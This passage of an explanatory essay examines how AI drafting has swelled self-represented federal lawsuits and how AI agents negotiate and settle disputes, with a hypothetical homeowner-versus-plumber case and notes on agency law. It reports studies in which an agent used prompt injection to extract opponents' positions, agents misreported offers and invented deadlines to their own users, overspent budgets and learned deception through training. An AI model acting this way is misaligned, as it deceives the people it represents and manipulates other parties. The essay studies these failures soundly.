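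Nearly all the growth came from people bringing suits. Cases in which only the claimant was self-represented rose from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while those in which only the defendant was self-represented fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Some of the new claimants may have replaced a lawyer with a chatbot, but the number of cases with lawyers did not fall, so if many did, other clients must have taken their place. One claimant, a software engineering manager named Nan Zhong, approached about 80 lawyers and organisations about suing four universities that had rejected his son, but none took the case, according to Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. He and his son drafted the complaints with AI in early 2025, and one suit has since partly survived a motion to dismiss.

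Shah and Levy also found that after 2022 the self-represented share of cases rose sharply in "simple" case types and barely changed in "complex" ones. They ranked 86 case types by how often people had represented themselves before AI and split the list so that each half held about the same number of cases. The simple half, where self-representation had been more common, includes civil rights (51 percent self-represented), foreclosure (31 percent) and employment discrimination (18 percent). The complex half includes patents (3 percent) and insurance (5 percent).

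This pattern would be expected if AI mainly helps people write complaints, since a patent suit also requires expert witnesses and months of evidence-gathering. But the contrast is partly due to how the groups were drawn. A 50 percent rise adds 25 points to a share of 50 percent and only 1.5 points to a share of 3 percent. Self-represented filings also grew in the complex half, from a much smaller base.

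Some of the growth in that half came from Vermont, where self-represented filings rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in the year to September 2024. Nearly all the new claimants were immigration applicants asking a judge to order the government to decide their delayed applications. A guide circulated online with instructions to draft the suit with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. Vermont had too few filings to explain the national rise, and all but six states had more self-represented filings in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

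*The New Pro Se* (2026), by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami, reaches a similar result from about 2.8 million federal filings. Cohen-Sasson counted only self-represented claimants, whose share rose from 11.3 percent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.9 percent after it, and to 22.3 percent in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. The trend steepened from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to 3 points a year, with no clear jump at the release date, a pattern that fits a tool people took up gradually. The share rose most in civil rights cases and in a mixed category of suits under other statutes. It hardly changed in intellectual property cases and fell in Social Security and immigration cases.

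### Signs of AI in the complaints

To check whether people were using AI, Shah and Levy ran 1,600 randomly chosen federal complaints, 200 from each year, through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and by people without lawyers, but it underrepresents people without lawyers because it comes from a public archive that depends on uploads by lawyers, journalists and researchers.

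Cohen-Sasson built his own measure for 12,842 self-represented complaints in the two categories that had grown most. A complaint scores high if it has sentences of even length, a varied vocabulary and many of the words chatbots overuse. Some people wrote that way before ChatGPT, so he counts only the increase over the earlier rate. That increase came to 13.9 percent of complaints in free prose and 4.3 percent of those on court forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's style. The free-prose complaints with high scores cited more law, with a median of 6 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in other recent ones. They also came more often from people who had not appeared before in his sample (79 percent against 70 percent), so habitual litigants do not account for them.

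AI-text detectors can be badly wrong about legal writing. *Detection Objection*, a paper by a Stanford team, examined complaints from four state courts, and Stanford HAI summarised it in November 2026 in *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. A single detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. Lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and repeat stock passages, which gives detectors less evidence, and developers may not have trained the detector on legal documents. Detectors commonly give each document a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for counting it as AI-written. If most complaints score close to that threshold, a small change to it can reclassify most of them.

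The Stanford team therefore calibrated the detectors on documents that AI had certainly helped to write, using court filings in which judges had found invented case citations, along with a set of matched controls. It then estimated how many complaints resembled the filings with invented citations more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara that share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar level for San Francisco, excluding debt collection cases in both counties. Among self-represented claimants in Santa Clara, the share rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). About a third of the complaints that lawyers filed there also showed signs of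 AI.

This casts some doubt on Shah and Levy's 18 percent, mostly because the true federal figure could well be higher. Pangram wrongly flagged only one in 800 older complaints, which suggests that it seldom mistakes human legal writing for AI. But that test does not measure how much AI writing Pangram misses, and the Stanford team found that existing detectors, including Pangram, either failed on legal filings or needed extensive tuning.

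### How the new cases end

Testing whether disputes are moving from courts to private bargaining requires data on how lawsuits end as well as how many are filed. Data on recent lawsuits are easy to misread because many are still open. Suppose half of all cases take 6 months and half take 18, and the data stop in December 2025. Cases from 2020 have all finished, and they took 12 months on average. Among cases from early 2025, only the 6-month ones have finished, so lawsuits seem to take half as long as before even though nothing has changed. The same error distorts the mix of outcomes if quick cases tend to end differently from slow ones.

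Shah and Levy correct for this by giving every case the same time to finish. Let R be the number of days between a case's filing and the end of the data, and T the number of days the case took. With a window of 180 days, the share of cases resolved is

(cases with R ≥ 180 and T ≤ 180) ÷ (cases with R ≥ 180)

Shah and Levy exclude a case filed in October 2025. They keep a 2018 case that took two years in the denominator but count it as unresolved, just as they would a slow case from 2025. For outcomes, they then compare only the cases that ended within the 180 days, so they learn nothing about how slower cases end. On their counts, well under half of self-represented cases end within that time.

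By this measure, self-represented cases end no faster or slower than they did before the pandemic. The mix of endings has changed only a little:

| Ending within 180 days | Cases per quarter before AI | Cases per quarter by spring 2025 | Share before AI | Share since |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dismissed by a judge | about 1,200 | over 2,500 | about 60% | 63% |
| Settled | about 390 | over 900 | about 20% | 23% |
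| Self-represented side lost | not given | not given | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented side won | not given | not given | under 1% | under 1% |

Settlements more than doubled, but there were about two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement. Every case that did not settle ended with some court decision, though many dismissals never reached the merits. The share of cases that courts decided therefore fell from about 80 to 77 percent, while the number they decided roughly doubled. Of the three meanings of displacement, the one about filings clearly fails in this group, and the one about the share a judge decides gets very slight support. Shah and Levy themselves treat the distribution of outcomes as stable.

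Lawsuits and settlements have both risen, as the settlement model predicts when suing becomes cheap enough to make small claims credible. There is no sign so far that defendants have stopped settling because they think self-represented claimants are bluffing. However, these figures don't include settlement amounts, so they can't show whether defendants are now, for example, settling twice as many cases for half as much each.

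Self-represented cases also now generate more docket entries each. A docket entry records one event in a case, such as a motion, a reply, an order or a hearing date. In the 54 of 94 federal districts with full records, self-represented cases generated 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days by spring 2025 than before AI. The number of cases rose about 87 percent, and entries per case rose 38 percent, from 16.9 to 23.3 (1.87 × 1.38 ≈ 2.58). The average increase in total entries since late 2022 was 64 percent, so most of the growth is recent.

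They also rose in cases with lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5. This complicates the assumption that AI makes litigation cheaper. A motion may cost a tenth of what it used to, but if each side files more motions and has to read and answer the other's, the cost of the whole case falls by less. Shah and Levy warn of such an arms race, which would also widen the settlement range.

In Cohen-Sasson's data, outcomes look worse for claimants in cases with signs of AI. Among finished free-prose cases since ChatGPT, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of those with signs of AI and 53.6 percent of the rest. About 47.8 percent of the cases with signs of AI ended before the defendant had formally answered, compared with 39 percent of the others. Claimants in cases with signs of AI won 6.4 percent of those with a clear judgment, compared with 8.4 percent for other claimants, but the lower figure represents only three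 wins in 47 cases, so the difference could easily be chance.

He suggests several reasons. A chatbot can add citations more readily than the specific facts that federal judges look for. Cheap drafting lets people file weaker claims, and a chatbot that tends to agree with its user may encourage someone with a poor case to file it. A defence lawyer told Law360 about a claimant who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI's help. The court struck most of them and dismissed the case, though the defence lawyer thought she would have recovered something if she had hired a lawyer.

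Timing may explain part of the gap in dismissals, because Cohen-Sasson does not correct for unfinished cases, a limit he acknowledges. Signs of AI became more common from quarter to quarter, so complaints with those signs are newer on average. The newer cases that have already ended are those that ended quickly, as early dismissals do. Shah and Levy's comparison avoids that problem but cannot separate AI-drafted complaints from the rest. Cohen-Sasson also does not compare settlement rates, which would be the best evidence of whether AI-drafted suits lead to bargains.

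### Did AI cause the rise?

Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts, a research body that serves American courts, accepts that people use AI to write complaints, as they do for everything else they write. But he told Law360 that nobody has been able to answer a harder question: "Is AI driving litigation that otherwise would not have come to court?" He points to rising consumer debt and defaults, and to the years around the last great recession, when self-represented federal filings rose by nearly 13 percent (from 2007 to 2013) without AI.

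Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* makes the same case and puts the recession-era increase at 42 percent between 2008 and 2012. It adds that filings were already recovering in 2021, and that people who cannot pay their debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers. It also blames reduced federal enforcement. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department had frozen new civil rights litigation, which left people to bring such claims themselves.

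Debt explains the pattern poorly. People who fall behind on a credit card become defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented claimants with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people too poor to pay the filing fee, dropped from 42.3 to 35.9 percent, when growing hardship should have raised it. Even a repeat of the 42 percent rise would be well below the increase seen in 2025, when self-represented filings were 79 percent above their old average.

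The enforcement argument is better because it predicts more claimants, especially in civil rights and consumer cases, and the largest yearly increase came in 2025. It doesn't explain the increase in 2024, under the previous administration, but the change in enforcement may well have added to a rise that was already under way.

Shah and Levy conclude only that the break is hard to explain unless AI played some part, and they do not claim to have shown causation. Everyone gained access to each new chatbot at the same time, so there is no comparable group without access, and they can only compare each court's present with its own past. The timing, the kinds of case, the spread across nearly every state and the text of the complaints all suggest that AI contributed, and no rival explanation fits all four. AI therefore probably caused a good part of the rise, though no one can yet say how much.

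The evidence from state courts is less clear. Their civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, and contract disputes drove the increase, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the National Center for State Courts, told Law360 that court administrators do not know for certain whether AI is responsible. Contract cases include suits by companies collecting debts, and Georgetown Law cites evidence that these companies also use AI. Tort filings were not rising, which fits badly with Thompson's forecast of more tort suits, although 2023 is too early to count heavily against it.

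### Disputes that never reach a court

These studies measured what happened after people got help with writing, and covered only filed disputes. None of them observed an AI agent bargaining.

American workers generally have to file an employment discrimination charge with a federal agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, before they can sue, so the agency's records include many disputes that never reach court. By Arbel's estimate, about 3.6 percent of the charges that the agency leaves unresolved become lawsuits, or 36 out of every 1,000. If AI led another 36 workers to sue, filings would double. If it instead helped 300 of the 964 who never sue to reach a private settlement, filings would not change. Court statistics would therefore readily show a litigation boom but could miss much larger growth in private bargaining.

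Even a fall in filings would not show that more people had settled, since they might have given up. An insurer could tell the difference because it knows how many claims it paid before anyone sued. So could an ombudsman, an official who handles complaints about companies or public bodies and knows how many ended by agreement. If private bargaining were replacing lawsuits, their records would show fewer lawsuits per 100 claims and more claims paid without one. Small-claims courts also matter, because they hear the disputes over small sums that agents could most easily settle. Trials have recently risen in the County Court in England and Wales, which handles small claims. That is not what we would expect if bargaining were replacing lawsuits, although the total does not separate out disputes in which somebody used AI.

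## How AI agents bargain and what the stronger agent gains

AI agents bargain in private, so court records contain little about how they do it. Researchers' knowledge comes from experiments, most of them about sales. An agent haggling over a used chair does much the same work as one settling a claim, except that if talks fail, the buyer still has his money, while the claimant has to sue or lose the claim.

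### The parts of a negotiation agent

Suppose a homeowner blames a plumber's faulty joint for ruining her kitchen floor and wants $5,000. Both use AI agents. Her instructions give her agent authority to settle for money, but it must ask her about anything else. It estimates that she has a 60 percent chance of winning, which makes the claim worth $3,000 on average. A small-claims case would cost her $300, so her reservation price, the least she should accept, is $2,700. The plumber's agent estimates her chance of winning at 50 percent and expects a hearing to cost him $700, mostly in missed work, so his reservation price, the most he should pay, is $3,200.

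An agent also needs a rule for making concessions. One simple kind goes by the clock:

ask at step t = opening − (opening − reservation price) × (t ÷ T)^k

Here t counts up from zero and T is the last step before the deadline. With k = 1 the agent concedes steadily, and with a higher k it holds out until near the end.

Her agent opens at $4,700 and attaches photographs and the repair bill. The plumber's agent replies that the floor was already damp and offers $1,200. With k = 1 and T = 5, each side then moves by $400 at a time, until hers asks for $3,100 and his offers $2,800. A sensible acceptance rule is to take any offer at least as good as the agent's own next proposal. Hers was about to ask for $2,700, so it accepts $2,800. Holding out gets a better settlement only from an agent that reacts to it, and the plumber's agent also bases its offers on time alone. With k = 3, her agent would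 therefore have ended up with the same $2,800, even though it would still have been asking for about $3,680 at that point.

Any of these parts can fail. The homeowner might mention that she hopes for about $3,500, and her agent might present that as the least she can take. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) calls this preference hardening. If the plumber won't go above $3,200, she has to sue, although she would have accepted $2,700. The estimate can also be wrong because the agent never asked the right question. If the repair bill includes an upgrade from laminate to oak and the real damage was $3,500, going to court is worth only $1,800 to her, yet her agent will turn down $2,500.

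An agent can give away its limit in its messages. If the plumber's agent writes that it can go up to $3,200, the customer's agent has no reason to accept less. If her agent checks only the price before accepting, it may sign a $2,800 settlement that also gives up her separate claim over a leaking boiler.

Some recent models fail even to compare an offer with their own limit. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that in simple price bargaining, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept offers that would have lost it money, although it had been given its own value or cost. One remedy is to have fixed rules compute every figure and let the language model only write the messages, as in the freight-rate agent described in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026). This prevents the other side from talking the agent past its limit,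 but fixed rules cannot judge whether a photograph of a damp floor should change the estimate.

### Warmth, dominance and the cost of no deal

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then conducted 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, the agents negotiated with each other over the sale of a chair, where only the price was open, and over a rental contract and a job contract, where the two sides could trade one term for another. A language model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and attention to the other side's needs) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own needs).

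Warm agents reached more deals than cold ones and earned more points when failed talks were counted. They earned fewer points in negotiations that ended in a deal, so their advantage came from avoiding failure. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal but were more likely to end without one. The scores describe instructions that people chose to write, so some other quality of the warm instructions, such as careful drafting, may explain part of the difference.

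Preparation also helped. The instructions that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations required the agent to work out its priorities, its price limits and the other side's likely needs before sending a message, and to keep that analysis hidden. Opposing agents gave this agent the second-highest satisfaction rating in the competition.

Whether a warm agent would do better than a dominant one in a dispute depends on what the claimant can get if talks fail. Suppose a warm agent settles 90 percent of claims like the homeowner's for $2,850 on average, and a dominant one settles 70 percent for $3,100. If she would never sue, a failed negotiation leaves her with nothing, so the warm agent gets her $2,565 on average and the dominant one $2,170. If she would sue and expects $2,700 after costs, the averages become $2,835 and $2,980, so the dominant agent is better. Results from sales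 therefore apply best to people who would drop the claim, and may mislead those who can credibly threaten to sue.

### What a better model is worth

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models buy and sell cars, electronics and real estate. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had one of five budgets, from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the wholesale cost. Each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

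Zhu and colleagues estimated how much money weaker models lose by comparing prices in 39 negotiations that ended in a deal in every pairing they studied. Their benchmark was DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, bargaining against itself. Weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more than the benchmark price when buying from DeepSeek-R1 and received about 7 to 14 percent less when selling to it. Because the wholesale cost stayed the same, the sellers' profits must have fallen by a larger percentage than the sale price. The buyers' losses were small partly because the benchmark price was only about 6 percent below retail, so they had little discount to lose.

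Some agents broke their instructions by buying over budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did so in 11.8 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 percent, compared with 0.4 to 3 percent for the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's newer ones. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to $900. Some buyers' agents also revealed budgets that were above the retail price. The sellers then raised their prices to match, and the buyers paid more than retail.

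Even agents that kept to their budgets bargained less hard when the budget was large. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points lower at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that gap exists because a buyer with a small budget can only complete deals at a discount. Still, the plumber would do better to give his agent a ceiling of $3,200 than to tell it how much he has in the bank. Other agents kept haggling after the seller named a final price, until the rounds ran out. A claimant's agent that did this could miss the legal deadline for suing.

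These models are now old, and no goods changed hands. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used newer models and real belongings. In December 2025 Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, who each received $100 to spend, about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack messaging system without asking anyone for approval. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

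Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. The average price was about $20. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its larger model is worth more, but it assigned the models at random and published its regression results.

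People with the weaker agent apparently did not notice the disadvantage. Participants rated each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had, a split that could easily be chance. A group of 28 is too small to establish that nobody could tell the difference. But the survey let participants compare results from all four markets, while a real user, like the homeowner with her $2,800, can't see what a better agent would have got her.

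Participants also could not make up for a weak model by telling it to bargain aggressively. These instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold or at what price, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

In a dispute, the settlement range limits what a stronger agent can gain by haggling. In the homeowner's case, the range runs from $2,700 to $3,200, so if both agents keep to their limits, haggling can shift the result by at most $500. Cheaper trials would narrow the range and make a better agent less valuable. The stronger agent can gain much more by changing the weaker one's estimate of the case. If the plumber's agent persuades the homeowner's agent that she has only a 40 percent chance of winning, her reservation price falls from $2,700 to $1,700. This kind of persuasion is easier in a dispute than in a sale, because few people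 know what a damp floor is worth in court, while anyone can look up what similar bikes sell for.

### When one agent misleads another

One agent in Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament used prompt injection to make opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Prompt injection means putting text in a message that the other side's model treats as an instruction. If an opponent later proposed worse terms than it had revealed, the agent replied with a stock question from the negotiation author Chris Voss, "How am I supposed to do that?" The agent was among the best at claiming value, but opposing agents rated it in the bottom 12 percent for satisfaction, which lowered its overall rank. A plumber who doesn't expect to deal with a homeowner again has little reason to care about such a rating.

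Ordinary pressure also works on AI agents. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), general-purpose models acting as buyers gained much less when sellers begged, insulted them or refused almost every offer. In one of these tests, even GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, gained almost nothing. Against the insulting seller, an agent trained specifically to bargain gained more than three times as much as the most capable general models.

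Training an agent to maximise its bargaining gains can also make it dishonest. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a small model trained this way, Qwen3-8B, learned to deceive. The five models tested without that training were surprisingly poor at exploiting an information advantage, and the less informed side gained from its ignorance. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness. Its agents worked out accurately what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this to get better terms, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. A company that uses a general model may therefore gain less from inside information than economists would expect. If it trains an agent to win more money, it may gain more, but the people on the other side will have more reason to distrust what the agent tells them.

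An agent can also mislead the person it represents. Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. In some, the agent could consult a user, played by another language model, who had to approve any deal. Having a user raised a party's payout by 13.7 percent on average. A consultation at the start produced about half that gain, and a user who only sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you" produced none.

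Agents with a user misbehaved toward the other side about twice as often, for example by threatening to turn to buyers who did not exist. In 14.3 percent of games they misbehaved toward the user. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48, and another invented a deadline to hurry its user into a decision. Misbehavior was not linked to better payouts. A principal who has to approve a settlement should therefore read the other side's offer rather than rely on the agent's summary.

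### Mediation by language models

None of the experiments so far involved a legal claim. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer with a simulation called AgentMediation. It uses 330 real civil disputes from a database published by the Supreme People's Court of China, and language models play both the parties and the mediator. The parties first receive a summary of the dispute and state their claims. The mediator then considers the facts, identifies the points in dispute and the relevant law, and proposes a solution. The parties bargain over it, and the mediator writes a final version.

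Each party follows one of five styles: competing, collaborating, compromising, avoiding or accommodating. Some mediators can search for legal provisions, while others rely on the model's training. By varying such conditions, Chen and colleagues produced more than 14,000 mediations. They count a mediation as successful only if every party accepts the final solution. A language model also rates how far the parties converged and how likely they are to go to court.

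Legal experts compared human and simulated versions of 20 disputes on 18 points, and on most points they usually saw no difference. They preferred the simulated mediator's first proposal in half of the disputes and the human mediator's in a tenth. For awareness of fairness, they preferred the human in a quarter of the disputes and the simulation in a tenth. The simulations also reproduced patterns that social scientists have described in people, such as superficial agreement.

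The court's database omits the mediation talks to protect privacy, so nobody can check the simulated bargaining against what the real parties said. The simulated parties also have no money at stake, and a model's rating of litigation risk cannot replace data on who later sued. Researchers could use AgentMediation to help choose which procedures to try on people, but courts cannot use its success rates to predict how many real disputes would settle.

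Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, put 164 people into a quarrel over a refund. Each played an online seller whom a buyer accused of sending the wrong basketball jersey, and the two had posted bad reviews of each other. A language model played the buyer. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator and some had none. Sellers lost their bonus if either side walked away, yet about half of the disputes ended that way:

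| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 58% |

Differences this small could be due to chance, and with so few disputes in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The AI mediator did reduce the sellers' anger and other negative emotions, and it suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the humans. The high rate of failure matters for legal disputes because people who feel wronged may give up money to avoid a deal, and an agent that calculates only a reservation price will not anticipate this.

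AI can help people prepare for mediation. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) found that an AI system raised people's self-reported trust and confidence roughly as much as human mediators did, and was better at inferring their preferences.

AI has had clearer success in improving deals that people have already made. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, once a pair had agreed, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the first only if both accepted. Both accepted 87 percent of the time. The revisions seldom changed the price and instead added terms that people had not thought of or had not dared to raise.

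Timing explains much of this. While the price is open, a buyer with an urgent launch date hides the date because the seller could use it to charge her more. Once the price is fixed, she can safely reveal the date and ask for a quick transfer. Similarly, after settling for $2,800, the homeowner might tell a neutral AI that she still needs a plumber for her boiler. The other party could do $600 worth of that work instead of paying $400 of the settlement in cash, and both would be better off. But the method starts from an agreement, so it cannot help when talks have failed.

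### When an agent's deal binds its principal

The agents in Project Deal closed sales without checking with anyone, and one bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. As Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* points out, the agents had only a general mandate from a short interview, so that purchase may have exceeded it. A settlement is also a contract, and an unwanted settlement can cost the principal far more than that purchase did.

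In the United States, Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already lets two automated systems form a contract even if no person reviews it. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to the law firm Proskauer. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably bind their users to contracts.

Suppose the plumber's agent, which he limited to $3,200, agrees to pay $4,000. If courts treat it like a human agent, whether he is bound depends on its authority. It had no actual authority to agree to that amount, because he never gave it any. But it may have had apparent authority. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that this exists when an outsider reasonably believes that an agent may act for its principal. If the plumber had written to the homeowner that his agent could settle the matter, he would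 probably be bound unless she knew about the limit. If she did know, she could not reasonably have believed that the agent was free to ignore it. He could also become bound by ratification, which means accepting an unauthorised deal after the fact, for instance by paying the first instalment once he knows the terms.

Courts might not apply the rules of agency law to software, since the traditional definition of an agent requires a person. They had not done so by October 2025, according to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) nonetheless looks to agency law for guidance on who is liable when an AI agent exceeds its authority.

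A court could instead treat the agent as a tool. A Canadian tribunal took that approach after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's defence was that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and had to answer for what it did itself. The tribunal instead treated it as part of the airline's website and made Air Canada pay, as Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* recounts. Under that approach, the $4,000 acceptance counts as the plumber's own, and his private limit is no defence. He would have to rely on the law of mistake, which helps him mainly if the homeowner knew something had gone wrong.

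Stanford Law School discusses another rule in the electronic transactions act, which lets an individual undo some mistakes made in dealing with another party's automated system if that system gave no chance to correct them. The rule fits this case badly because the plumber's own software made the mistake.

Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association (AAA), and the law professor David Hoffman address this uncertainty in *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure, and The Courts Are Coming* (2026). They argue that market competition is unlikely to supply the missing rules, according to a summary in the AAA's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* Courts and regulators would then apply doctrines designed for people, with costly, fragmented and unpredictable results. McCormack and Hoffman want the companies that build these systems, and the institutions that support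 them, to design the rules and records in advance instead. The AAA provides private arbitration, so it stands to gain if those rules send disputes to arbitration.

An interview for Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) covered how ratification could bind companies to their agents' contracts and how hard it may be to prove what two agents agreed. It also raised the possibility that an error repeated by an agent in thousands or millions of transactions could lead to a class action, in which one lawsuit covers many people. For example, if an insurer's agent put the same unlawful clause into 50,000 settlements, those privately settled disputes could end up in court together.

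The AAA's podcast episode *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* describes the Legal Context Protocol, an open technical standard meant to let agents find and verify the legal terms attached to a transaction. The standard could make it easier to prove what the homeowner's and the plumber's agents agreed to. But a reliable record of a $4,000 settlement would not by itself establish whether the plumber's agent had authority to accept it.

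The plumber can avoid most of this trouble by not letting his agent accept offers. The agent would tell the homeowner in its first message that only he can agree to a settlement, so she would have little basis for believing otherwise. It would then bring him each serious offer. Professional rules for American lawyers similarly leave the decision to settle to the client. Approval takes the plumber a few minutes per dispute, which is little work for someone with one claim, but a company with 50,000 claims would have to hire people to approve settlements or set a sum below which its agent may settle alone.

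## Companies that dispute often against people who dispute once

A company with 50,000 claims has advantages over the people it bargains with, though it may find its agents harder to supervise than the plumber does. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, divided parties into repeat players and one-shot players. An insurer can lose any single case without much harm and has the money to plan for the long run. An accident victim's claim may be worth more than everything else she owns, while a short-changed shopper's claim may be too small to be worth enforcing. Galanter thought of the two types as ends of a scale and presented the essay as conjectures.

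### Which advantages a cheap agent removes

Suppose a driver hurts her neck in a crash and claims against the other driver's insurer, which handles 10,000 such claims a year. Expertise is the easiest of the insurer's advantages on Galanter's list for an AI agent to remove. The insurer has specialists and spends little to start each new case. Galanter noted that claims adjusters, who are not lawyers, provide competent help without a lawyer's fee. An agent can now do similar work for the driver by listing the medical records she needs, tracking deadlines and answering the adjuster's letters.

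A repeat player also prepares before any dispute begins, by writing the standard contract, asking for the deposit and keeping the records. An agent that the other side brings in afterwards has to work with those terms and records. A tenant who uses an agent before signing can learn that a clause is bad, but the landlord can let the flat to someone else if the tenant objects. Regular users of a court also get to know its staff, and software can't give a one-time debtor that familiarity. In one court that Galanter describes, the clerk spread the big creditors' cases over different days for convenience, and seemed readier to believe them than the debtors, who were strangers.

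An insurer can also build a reputation for going to trial, which makes its final offers believable, while the driver has no record to point to. Galanter saw one advantage for the driver, who can fight as hard as she likes without fear of reprisal because she will never deal with the insurer again. If she seems angry enough to waste money on a trial, she may get a better offer. An agent that simply calculates her reservation price could lose her the advantage of seeming angry. A company that ran agents for thousands of drivers could build a reputation for suing over low offers, but it would then be a repeat player itself, with its own reasons to fight some cases and drop others.

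The insurer can also bear the risk of a trial more easily than the driver can. Suppose she has an even chance of winning $40,000 and otherwise gets nothing. Her claim is worth $20,000 on average, but if she owes a hospital $15,000, she may well accept a $15,000 settlement to be sure of covering the bill. An insurer that fought 1,000 such cases would pay about $20 million, and the total would rarely differ from that by more than $1.3 million, so it can budget for trials as a routine expense. An AI agent can tell the driver her exact odds, but she would still owe the hospital if she lost.

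The remaining advantages concern the law itself. Repeat players can spend money to make sure favourable rules take effect in practice, although agents that tell people their rights could do the same for rules that protect one-shot players. Repeat players also lobby for favourable rules, and they influence which cases a judge decides by settling those likely to produce a bad ruling and litigating the others. Galanter cites a study of car manufacturers that could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a dealer's lawsuit they could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide them in later cases. AI would lower the dealer's legal costs but give him no reason to care about the next dealer's case. He would still take the $10,000, and precedent would still reflect the manufacturers' choices.

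A cheap agent therefore closes much of the gap in expertise but leaves most of the companies' other advantages in place. How much this matters depends on which advantages produce the results, and there is little evidence on that. *Afterword*, Galanter's 1975 follow-up, reported data from courts in Baltimore, Cleveland and Milwaukee. Organisations, meaning businesses and government bodies, won completely in 65 percent of the cases they brought against individuals, while individuals won completely in 20 percent of the cases they brought against organisations. Of every 100 lawsuits, 26 ended in a complete win for an organisation over an individual, and fewer than three in a complete win for an individual over an organisation. Organisations may bring easier cases, such as claims for unpaid bills, but they also did better within almost every common type of case.

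Galanter conceded that there was no direct evidence linking this pattern to the advantages he listed. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* finds that a large body of later research confirms that repeat players succeed. *A Classic at 25* (1999) objects that nobody had yet shown that repeat play is important in litigation, or even that the "haves" clearly come out ahead. Much of the research compares individuals with organisations, which differ in wealth as well as experience. Cheap agents should help a good deal if experience explains the results, but less if wealth does.

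### Knowing what a claim is worth

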